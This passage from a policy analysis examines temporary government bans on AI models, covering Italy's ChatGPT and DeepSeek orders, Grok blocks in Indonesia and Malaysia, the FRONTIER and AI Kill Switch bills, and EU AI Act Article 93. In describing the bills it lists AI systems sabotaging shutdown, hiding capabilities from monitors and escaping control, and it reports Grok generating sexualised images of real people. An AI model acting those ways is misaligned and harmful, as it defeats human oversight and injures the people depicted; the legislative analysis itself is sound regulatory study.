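The judge decided only that the wrong regulator had imposed the penalty. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mostly with the regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU office. OpenAI had no EU office at the time of the ban, so each national regulator could act. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. Italy's regulator, the Garante, argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before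 that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case to Ireland immediately.

The judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. The 2023 ban was not under review either. Three years after the ban, no court had decided whether it was justified, and OpenAI had paid nothing. An AI law with several regulators could avoid this by letting the regulator that imposes a ban finish the case, even if the company later opens an office elsewhere.

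### The three-month limit in Article 66

The Rome court mentioned Article 66 of the GDPR, an exception to the one-stop shop that would be useful for temporary bans. It lets a national regulator act immediately, in exceptional circumstances, when people's rights and freedoms urgently need protection. The measure applies only in the regulator's own country and for a stated period of at most three months. The regulator must promptly send its reasons to the European Commission, the other regulators concerned and the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit.

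If the regulator thinks the problem needs a lasting solution, it can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or a binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. The regulator therefore can't make its emergency measure permanent on its own, and the measure expires if nobody acts.

The Board has both granted and refused such requests. In 2021 it refused to extend a three-month order from Hamburg against Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, because it was not convinced that the matter was urgent. In 2023 Norway temporarily banned Meta from relying on certain legal grounds to target advertising based on people's online behaviour. A week before the Norwegian order was due to expire, the Board decided that the ban should become permanent across the European Economic Area.

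Italy didn't need Article 66 in 2023, but it would probably need it to act alone against OpenAI now. The procedure is a good model for an AI law because it combines a short time limit, written reasons and a decision by an outside body. It can't be used unchanged against a hacking function, because that may involve no misuse of personal data and would more naturally fall under the EU's AI Act.

### What programmers and investors lost

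Italy's sudden ban let economists compare Italians with people in similar countries who still had ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell from roughly 2.4 to 1.2 per cent in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

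*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this study with one of over 36,000 users. It added Spain and compared the four working days before Italy's ban with the four after it. Overall output and quality did not change significantly, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to record any output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot, or just distracting them.

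Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion with a longer study. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4 per cent. It also reduced their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, reviews and discussions of other people's work rose by 9.6 per cent. ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity most, which contradicts the earlier finding.

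The longer study is the better guide to the harm from a month-long ban, because four days may be too short for the loss of help to affect finished work. But all these studies measure activity on GitHub, not the value of the software. The chatbot was also only four months old and had good substitutes, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that kept working throughout. Many firms now use AI for far more of their programming, so losing a leading model today would probably do more harm.

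Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were getting around the ban. Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which disguise an internet connection in a way that is harder to detect, rose by roughly 9 per cent. The searches don't prove that people succeeded, and the researchers had no daily figures for VPN use. But the searches faded within days, which is consistent with people quickly regaining access.

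Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that, during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, share returns were about 9 per cent lower for Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI than for those with low exposure. That is a surprisingly large effect for the temporary loss of one chatbot. Investors may have feared stricter AI regulation in general, so the figure shouldn't be read as the cost of losing ChatGPT.

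### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante acted even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, it asked the company about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the ban. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* describes the ban as nationwide, but people could keep using copies of the downloadable model.

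South Korea's restriction was narrower and applied to new downloads of DeepSeek's app. These stopped on the evening of 15 February 2025, about a month after the app's launch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission advised existing users not to enter personal information. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) reported that the website stayed available. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes the company as pausing downloads itself while it worked with the authorities.

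South Korea's suspension of new DeepSeek downloads limited the number of new users. Existing users could keep using the app, but the suspension did little to protect them. On 24 April 2025, the country's privacy commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched. Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day suspension.

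DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version. Profit's *DeepSeek AI service reopens to South Korean users after suspension* (2025) adds that users could now refuse the transfer of their data to companies in China and the United States. This addressed the lack of consent but couldn't undo earlier transfers. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company had accepted the government's recommendations only in part.

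### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had already sent notices to X and its AI company, xAI, but that the companies had relied mainly on users to report abuse.

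X first limited image generation on the network to paying customers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced further safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February after X promised in writing to make improvements, but warned that it would block Grok again if it found new violations.

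These changes can't be attributed to the blocks alone, because Britain had opened an investigation and several other governments were threatening action. The changes also weren't fully effective, since journalists who tested Grok after the January announcement sometimes still obtained sexualised images of people who had not consented.

### What the companies conceded

| Service and country | From warning to restriction | What stayed available | Length |
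|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 10 days after the bug | Copilot; ChatGPT through a VPN | About 4 weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 2 days after the regulator's questions | Downloaded models | No fixed end |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | About a month after launch | Website and installed apps | 72 days |
| Grok, Indonesia | About two weeks after complaints spread | The rest of X; Grok through a VPN | 22 days |
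| Grok, Malaysia | About two weeks after complaints spread | The rest of X; Grok through a VPN | 12 days |

Short bans can win concessions when a company wants the market and the changes are cheap. The best evidence is from Italy, where the Garante asked OpenAI for specific changes and got most of them within weeks. DeepSeek's reply to the same regulator suggests that a ban has much less influence over a company that denies that the law applies to it.

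The concessions worked best where the stated harm was a missing choice or explanation, which a company can supply with a form or a notice. They worked less well on the models' output. In November 2024, 18 months after it let ChatGPT return, the Garante wrote that the problem of the chatbot's false statements about people was far from solved.

A dangerous hacking function is closer to the harder problem, so a regulator shouldn't do as Indonesia did and restore access based on a written promise. The regulator would also need the developer to restrict the function worldwide. Italy could protect the data of people in Italy by acting alone, but a national block on a hacking tool wouldn't protect Italian companies from attackers abroad.

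## Time limits and safeguards in AI bills and the EU AI Act

The governments that stopped Fable 5, ChatGPT and Grok all used laws written for other purposes. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the draft closest to a product intervention power for AI. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model for a limited time in an emergency.

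Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They took its core from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the time from draft to bill at seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress.

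Trahan published a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision sets a federal minimum for AI regulation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it still gives the government power to block dangerous models. The time limits below come from the July text, and the revision may have changed them. Neither version is law, and either would have to start again in the new Congress if it doesn't pass before 3 January 2027.

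### What would count as an emergency

The Secretary could act against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. All of this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

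- It gives help that isn't publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

These figures prevent bans over minor faults, but they also exclude a common kind of hacking. If criminals used a model to break into 10,000 companies separately, costing each an average of $200,000, the total would be $2 billion, yet no single incident would come near $1 billion. The Secretary would have to argue that the same model could also contribute to one enormous attack.

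The bill specifies how large the disaster must be but not how likely. If a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each week of a $10 billion attack, two Secretaries could reasonably disagree about whether the risk is material or remote. The bill also sets no period for an "impending" catastrophe, whereas the phenformin test covered only harm that was likely to occur before the ordinary process could finish.

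The condition about help that isn't publicly available would have been hard to apply in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could do the same thing, which would seem to make the help publicly available. But a separate exclusion covers only information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. This suggests that the drafters did not want to exempt a model because others had the same abilities. If a court agreed, the Secretary could ban one of several equally capable models, and attackers could switch to the others.

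In Australia, Cigno argued that the harm came from its service contract, not from the loan. The bill handles this kind of argument better, because a developer could escape responsibility for harm from its model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Section 8 applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of the bill's other duties depend on revenue and spending, but this power doesn't, so it would cover a small company with a very large model. It would probably also cover a foreign developer that sells to Americans, though Commerce would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

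### What an order could restrict

An order could cover all use of a model or only some uses, such as those by particular people, for particular purposes or through particular deployment channels. It could also depend on whether the developer has safeguards in place. For example, if a model could break into company networks, the Secretary could prohibit autonomous hacking through the public API unless the developer runs a filter that passes a specified test. Approved security teams could still use the function, and the chat app could stay online.

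The Secretary could also restrict internal use, so section 8 could have stopped the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach if the risk had been large enough.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would extend to models made by retraining, compressing or merging the original weights. It would also cover new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. An order that named only Kimi K3 would therefore have covered K3.1 Pro.

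But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would probably cover a cloud company that resells the model. It would not cover someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights, so section 8 could do very little about a model whose weights were already public.

### From a provisional order to a final one

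A provisional order would take effect immediately, based on a preliminary finding. Before issuing one, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait, but would then have to promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order.

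The table shows the latest date for each step, using the example of an order served on 12 June 2026, the day of the Fable 5 order.

| Day | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect | 12 June 2026 |
| 3 | The Secretary sends the order and the reasons for it to Congress | 15 June |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing, if it wants one | 22 June |
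| 40 | The Secretary decides an application received on day 10 | 22 July |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | 27 July |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 25 October |
| 225 | A 90-day renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews it again | 23 January 2027 |

A developer can shorten the provisional stage by applying for a hearing early. If it applies on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31. The provisional order lapses a week after the decision, on day 38 at the latest, unless a final order has replaced it.

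Commerce would have to give the developer all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That would be a large improvement on what happened in June, when officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. However, the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final determination, so the official who issued the order would also decide whether it was justified.

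A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, Commerce must also apply them to the model and attach the results. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them Commerce could issue final orders with no technical assessment. A better rule would allow final orders only after Commerce had published a test and applied it.

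The Secretary can't extend the provisional stage by issuing a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. This is more sensible than the British rule, which stops the FCA from repeating a temporary rule for a year even when new evidence appears.

The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each. Every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time, so the Secretary couldn't simply point to the original finding, as ESMA largely did. But the new finding doesn't require new evidence, because the Secretary could conclude from the same test results that nothing had changed. The person who imposed the ban also decides whether to renew it.

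The rules on ending an order are the best part of the section. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria, or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asks for the order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

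### Publication, courts and penalties

Congress would learn of every order within three days, but the public might not. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but need not publish provisional orders. If a provisional order lapses after 45 days, Commerce must tell Congress but never has to publish anything about it. A Secretary who regretted an order could therefore avoid publicity by letting it lapse instead of lifting it early. Requiring a short public notice for every provisional order would remove that incentive, and customers would notice the shutdown anyway.

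Courts could not review or block a provisional order before a final order replaced it, except to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If no final order followed, the bill seems to allow no ordinary court review, even after the ban ended. A Secretary could therefore impose a 45-day ban on weak evidence and let it lapse without having to defend it in court.

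Supporters of this limit can reasonably argue that emergency orders would achieve little if judges routinely suspended them within hours. Ordinary litigation might not finish within 45 days anyway; in the phenformin case, the judge took 53 days just to decide whether to block the suspension. But that doesn't justify preventing a review afterwards. Such a review would not delay emergency orders, and future Secretaries would learn from it what evidence they need.

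A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. If the developer sued on day 45, the court would have to set the schedule by day 55, 80 days before the order lapsed. The judge might therefore rule while the result still mattered, which the Australian courts did not do for the short-term credit order. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

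Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export law for that purpose, their order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

This protection has a serious weakness, because it depends on the official's reason for acting. Lutnick gave no reason in the June letter. Another Secretary could describe the danger as a $500 million risk instead of a $1 billion one, or as a worry about foreign customers, and keep using export law without a time limit. A court could look for the real reason, but that would take time. The bill would also give developers the most protection when their models seem most dangerous. Congress could correct this by making section 8 the only basis for emergency restrictions that rest on a model's capabilities.

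Anyone bound by an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of each violation. A developer that ignored an order for all 45 days would owe up to $450 million for a single continuing violation. That is a small sum for Anthropic, which Hashim and colleagues report was worth $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. The prison sentence of up to ten years for wilfully breaking an order would probably matter more to its executives.

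### The Fable 5 order under section 8

Lutnick could have stopped Fable 5 just as quickly under this bill, but he would have had to put a preliminary case in writing. If Amazon's technique exposed only minor, already known flaws, as Anthropic said, he would have struggled to explain how a single incident could cause $1 billion of damage. The administration's description of a "cyber weapon" would have fitted the definition much better, and he would have had to explain the basis for it in the order.

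The telephone warning that Anthropic described would probably have been too vague to count as proper notice. Lutnick would have had to explain in writing why there was no time to give fuller notice. Congressional committees would have received his reasons by 15 June, three days before four House members wrote to ask for the technical evaluations.

The controls ended on day 18, well inside the provisional stage. Even if Anthropic had applied for a hearing on the first evening, Lutnick would not have had to decide until 12 July, 12 days after he lifted the order. When Legion sued on day 11, the bill would have allowed a court to hear only a constitutional claim. The dispute would therefore still have ended in negotiation, but Anthropic would have had a written statement of what it had to fix.

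Lutnick would have had to publish an explanation, subject to redactions, when he partly relaxed the order on day 14 and again when he lifted it. Those explanations might have shown whether officials were satisfied with the new filter or cared more about which foreign customers had access to Mythos.

The bill would also have weakened the government's position in the talks. Lutnick could not lawfully have kept the ban in place to obtain Anthropic's promise of early access to future models, because that promise had nothing to do with whether Fable 5 was still dangerous. But Anthropic had no quick way to enforce that rule in court and might have made the same promise to get its product back sooner.

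### Bills that start from incidents or licences

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

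Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents would include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring system or escaping control, and unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage. The bill would exclude incidents during structured testing.

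The damage threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, but officials would generally have to wait for something to go wrong. Amazon's researchers found their technique in testing, so their discovery would not have been enough for an order against Fable 5. The exclusion for testing also makes it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would count. The bill should exclude only tests that have no effects outside the test environment.

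An order under this bill has no expiry date. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It could therefore reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but if it lost, the order could continue indefinitely. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day.

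The best argument for the bill is that it requires developers to prepare. A regulator can order a shutdown in an hour, but the order achieves nothing if the developer has never built the means to carry it out. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Congress could combine this bill's technical requirements with the FRONTIER Act's time limits, because they address different problems.

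Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which developers of advanced models would need approval before release. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress similarly sees the government's July decision to clear GPT-5.6 for a broad launch as making official approval a normal step before release.

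Of these approaches, only licensing would reliably catch a dangerous model before its developer published the weights. It would also require officials to examine every advanced model, including the safe ones, and they would still need a temporary power for faults they missed.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties and due process. Maloy argues that companies should show they have done the necessary work before wide release and let outsiders check it.

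Hashim and colleagues report that the later discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could shorten the slowest part of an intervention, because officials would already know the model and have access to the evidence when a warning arrived. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

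Hashim and colleagues also report that California's November proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes legislators' plan to station safety auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models. The state has a practical advantage because several leading developers have their headquarters there. But a single state's order could cut off users across the country and abroad who had no say in it.

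The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked part of California's plan by overriding state rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. It did not list emergency shutdowns among those subjects, and the clause that made section 8 exclusive applied only to federal officials. California might therefore have kept a shutdown power but lost the monitors who could tell it when to use that power. None of the three leading federal bills now overrides stronger state laws.

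| Proposal | What would allow a restriction | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | No limit |
| MONITOR Act | A developer's failure to obtain approval before release | Until officials approve the model |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger | Not stated in the sponsors' announcement |
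| California's proposals | An emergency | Unclear |
| Atlantic Council | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | 30 days, renewable on new evidence |

The Atlantic Council's first period is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's and its renewal rule is stricter. Thirty days would be enough for a repair like Anthropic's new Fable 5 filter, although a more precise filter could take longer. But the FRONTIER Act's forward-looking trigger would suit an emergency power better than a requirement of ongoing harm, especially if the damage threshold were lower and counted many linked attacks together.

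### The arguments over a federal power

Five Democratic senators argued for public rules in August, after the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), they asked the administration to explain within 30 days what process and standards it used to restrict models. They argued that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models while letting the government act quickly. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque.

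Obernolte also promised developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, argued that fixed rules can't keep up with AI and that the government should rely on competing independent auditors. His argument supports the bill's auditing system better than its emergency power, which depends on officials making a sound decision in a few hours.

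In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Policy Gradients, which supported the FRONTIER Act, noted that the July bill took a narrower approach and generally left states in control of how people deploy and use AI. The November revision goes further toward answering Bullock's objection.

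Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three leading ones and sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore release a risky model without breaking any federal safety rule. The emergency power in Section 8 would then have to address risks that ordinary rules could address earlier and with less disruption.

In October, Politico published an alternative draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. A company that lost its main product to an unexplained order has good reason to want limits on the government. But a law that protected developers by removing the government's power to act early would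 leave officials with little except informal pressure.

Schiff has welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) describes independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions and wants the law to require them. Monitors could warn a regulator earlier than customers or competitors do, but they would need a way to report directly to officials who could act on the warnings.

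Congress has been slow to choose among these ideas. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Committees approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

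### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also request two milder measures. It can ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, such as documenting the model. If its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk (broadly, large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can ask the provider to take steps to reduce that risk.

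Article 93 requires all three kinds of request to be necessary and appropriate, but it doesn't require a specific finding before the Commission requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, the article sets a clearer condition for asking a provider to improve its safeguards than for asking it to withdraw the model. The general EU principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from making such requests carelessly, because it would have to show that a milder measure would not work. Still, a provider can't tell from the article what evidence would justify a withdrawal.

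Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk promises to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement over Fable 5 had a similar structure, but the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision. The dialogue is optional, so it need not delay an urgent case. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, with an exception for urgent cases.

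The duties on providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, 33 days after the Fable 5 order ended. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model in the four months since enforcement began, but that is too short a time to conclude that it never will.

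The Commission's stated priorities make it unlikely to use its powers early against companies that cooperate. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the Commission plans to focus on whether companies that signed its voluntary code of practice follow it, and has told them to expect "increased trust". This is a sensible use of limited staff for routine supervision, but it would be a poor reason to wait after a credible warning, since a company can follow the code and still release a model with a dangerous fault. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models that likewise focuses on developers implementing and publishing safety frameworks, which help more with prevention than with emergencies.

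Article 93 sets no expiry or review date for restrictions. The Commission could restrict a model for 60 days or leave the end date open. If it left the date open, the provider would have to go to court or persuade the Commission to reconsider. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the article also doesn't require the regulator to state what would end the restriction. The Commission could adopt both safeguards without new legislation by publishing a policy that every urgent request will include an end date and conditions for the model's return. Because the Commission could change that policy at any time, amending the AI Act would give providers firmer protection.

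## How temporary bans fare in court

No court has reviewed a temporary ban on an AI model under a law written for that purpose. But judges have reviewed temporary bans on drugs, mining, building and short selling, and in 2026 two American courts ruled on emergency measures against Anthropic.

### Giving the power to an agency

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so an agency can ban things only if Congress has given it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The leading case on temporary bans is the Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had a home laboratory for making Euphoria, a temporarily banned drug. A permanent ban usually took six to 12 months, and chemists used the delay to sell slightly altered versions of illegal drugs. Congress had therefore let the attorney general ban a substance for a year, with a possible six-month extension,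 if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

The Toubys argued that this gave the attorney general too much power. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the law limited how the attorney general could use it. The attorney general had to consider the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health, and publish 30 days' notice. The attorney general could put a drug in the strictest category only after finding that it had no accepted medical use. The Court also allowed one official to both ban a drug and prosecute people for making it, because the Constitution doesn't dictate how Congress divides power within the executive branch. By the same reasoning, Congress could let the Commerce Department impose, review and renew an AI ban, even if that would be unwise.

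The drug law also barred court review of temporary orders. The justices accepted this because it only postponed review for up to 18 months, and because a defendant could still challenge the order when prosecuted for breaking it. Justice Marshall thought the Constitution required this defence. The FRONTIER Act's limits on reviewing provisional orders might survive if courts read them the same way, but a developer would have to break the order and risk prison to use the defence.

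The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is much more detailed than principles the Supreme Court has accepted, such as "public interest" in broadcasting. The Court kept its lenient test for such principles in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), with three justices dissenting.

EU law has been stricter about agencies since *Meroni*, a 1958 case that allowed EU institutions to delegate only clearly defined powers. Britain relied on it in 2012 to challenge ESMA's emergency power over short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014), the Advocate General, who advises the court, described the danger as agencies becoming "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

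The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld ESMA's power in *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), relying on the many limits placed on it. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat that national authorities had failed to deal with. It had to weigh side effects, consult the EU body that monitors financial risk, notify national regulators, and review each measure at least every three months. The court concluded that the power was precisely defined and that judges could review its use.

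The Advocate General had reached the opposite result on a separate point. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the Advocate General objected that the treaty article behind ESMA's power allowed only the harmonisation of national laws, whereas the power replaced national decisions. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticises the judgment as too brief and says it did not fully answer this argument.

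The *Meroni* limits matter less for Article 93 of the AI Act because the Commission itself holds the power. If lawmakers moved that power to a specialist AI agency, Article 93 would need tighter conditions to satisfy those limits.

### Acting before a hearing

American officials can sometimes seize property or close a business before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry that officials considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards and make them prove it.

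*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer model for AI. Federal inspectors could stop a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement.

A temporary suspension can be unconstitutional if the hearing to challenge it comes too late. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but had to ensure a prompt one afterward. The law failed that test because it set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials another 30 days to decide, so the trainer could serve the whole suspension before getting an answer.

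The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the same problem, since a decision on day 40 of a 45-day order leaves only five days to correct a mistake. The government could cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), which allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official. But a grand jury had already charged that official with a crime, so someone outside the agency had examined the evidence. An independent laboratory's test could provide a similar outside check for an AI ban.

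To decide how much process someone is owed, judges use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

### Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, the government declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

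Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the *Mathews* test and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The company stood to lose its reputation and its right to compete for government work. The risk of error was high because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. The Pentagon had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic has no access to models once the Pentagon has deployed them, which the company could easily have explained if asked.

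Lin accepted that urgency can justify acting first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But the government had shown no urgency, and it couldn't claim secrecy because it had put its whole record on the public docket.

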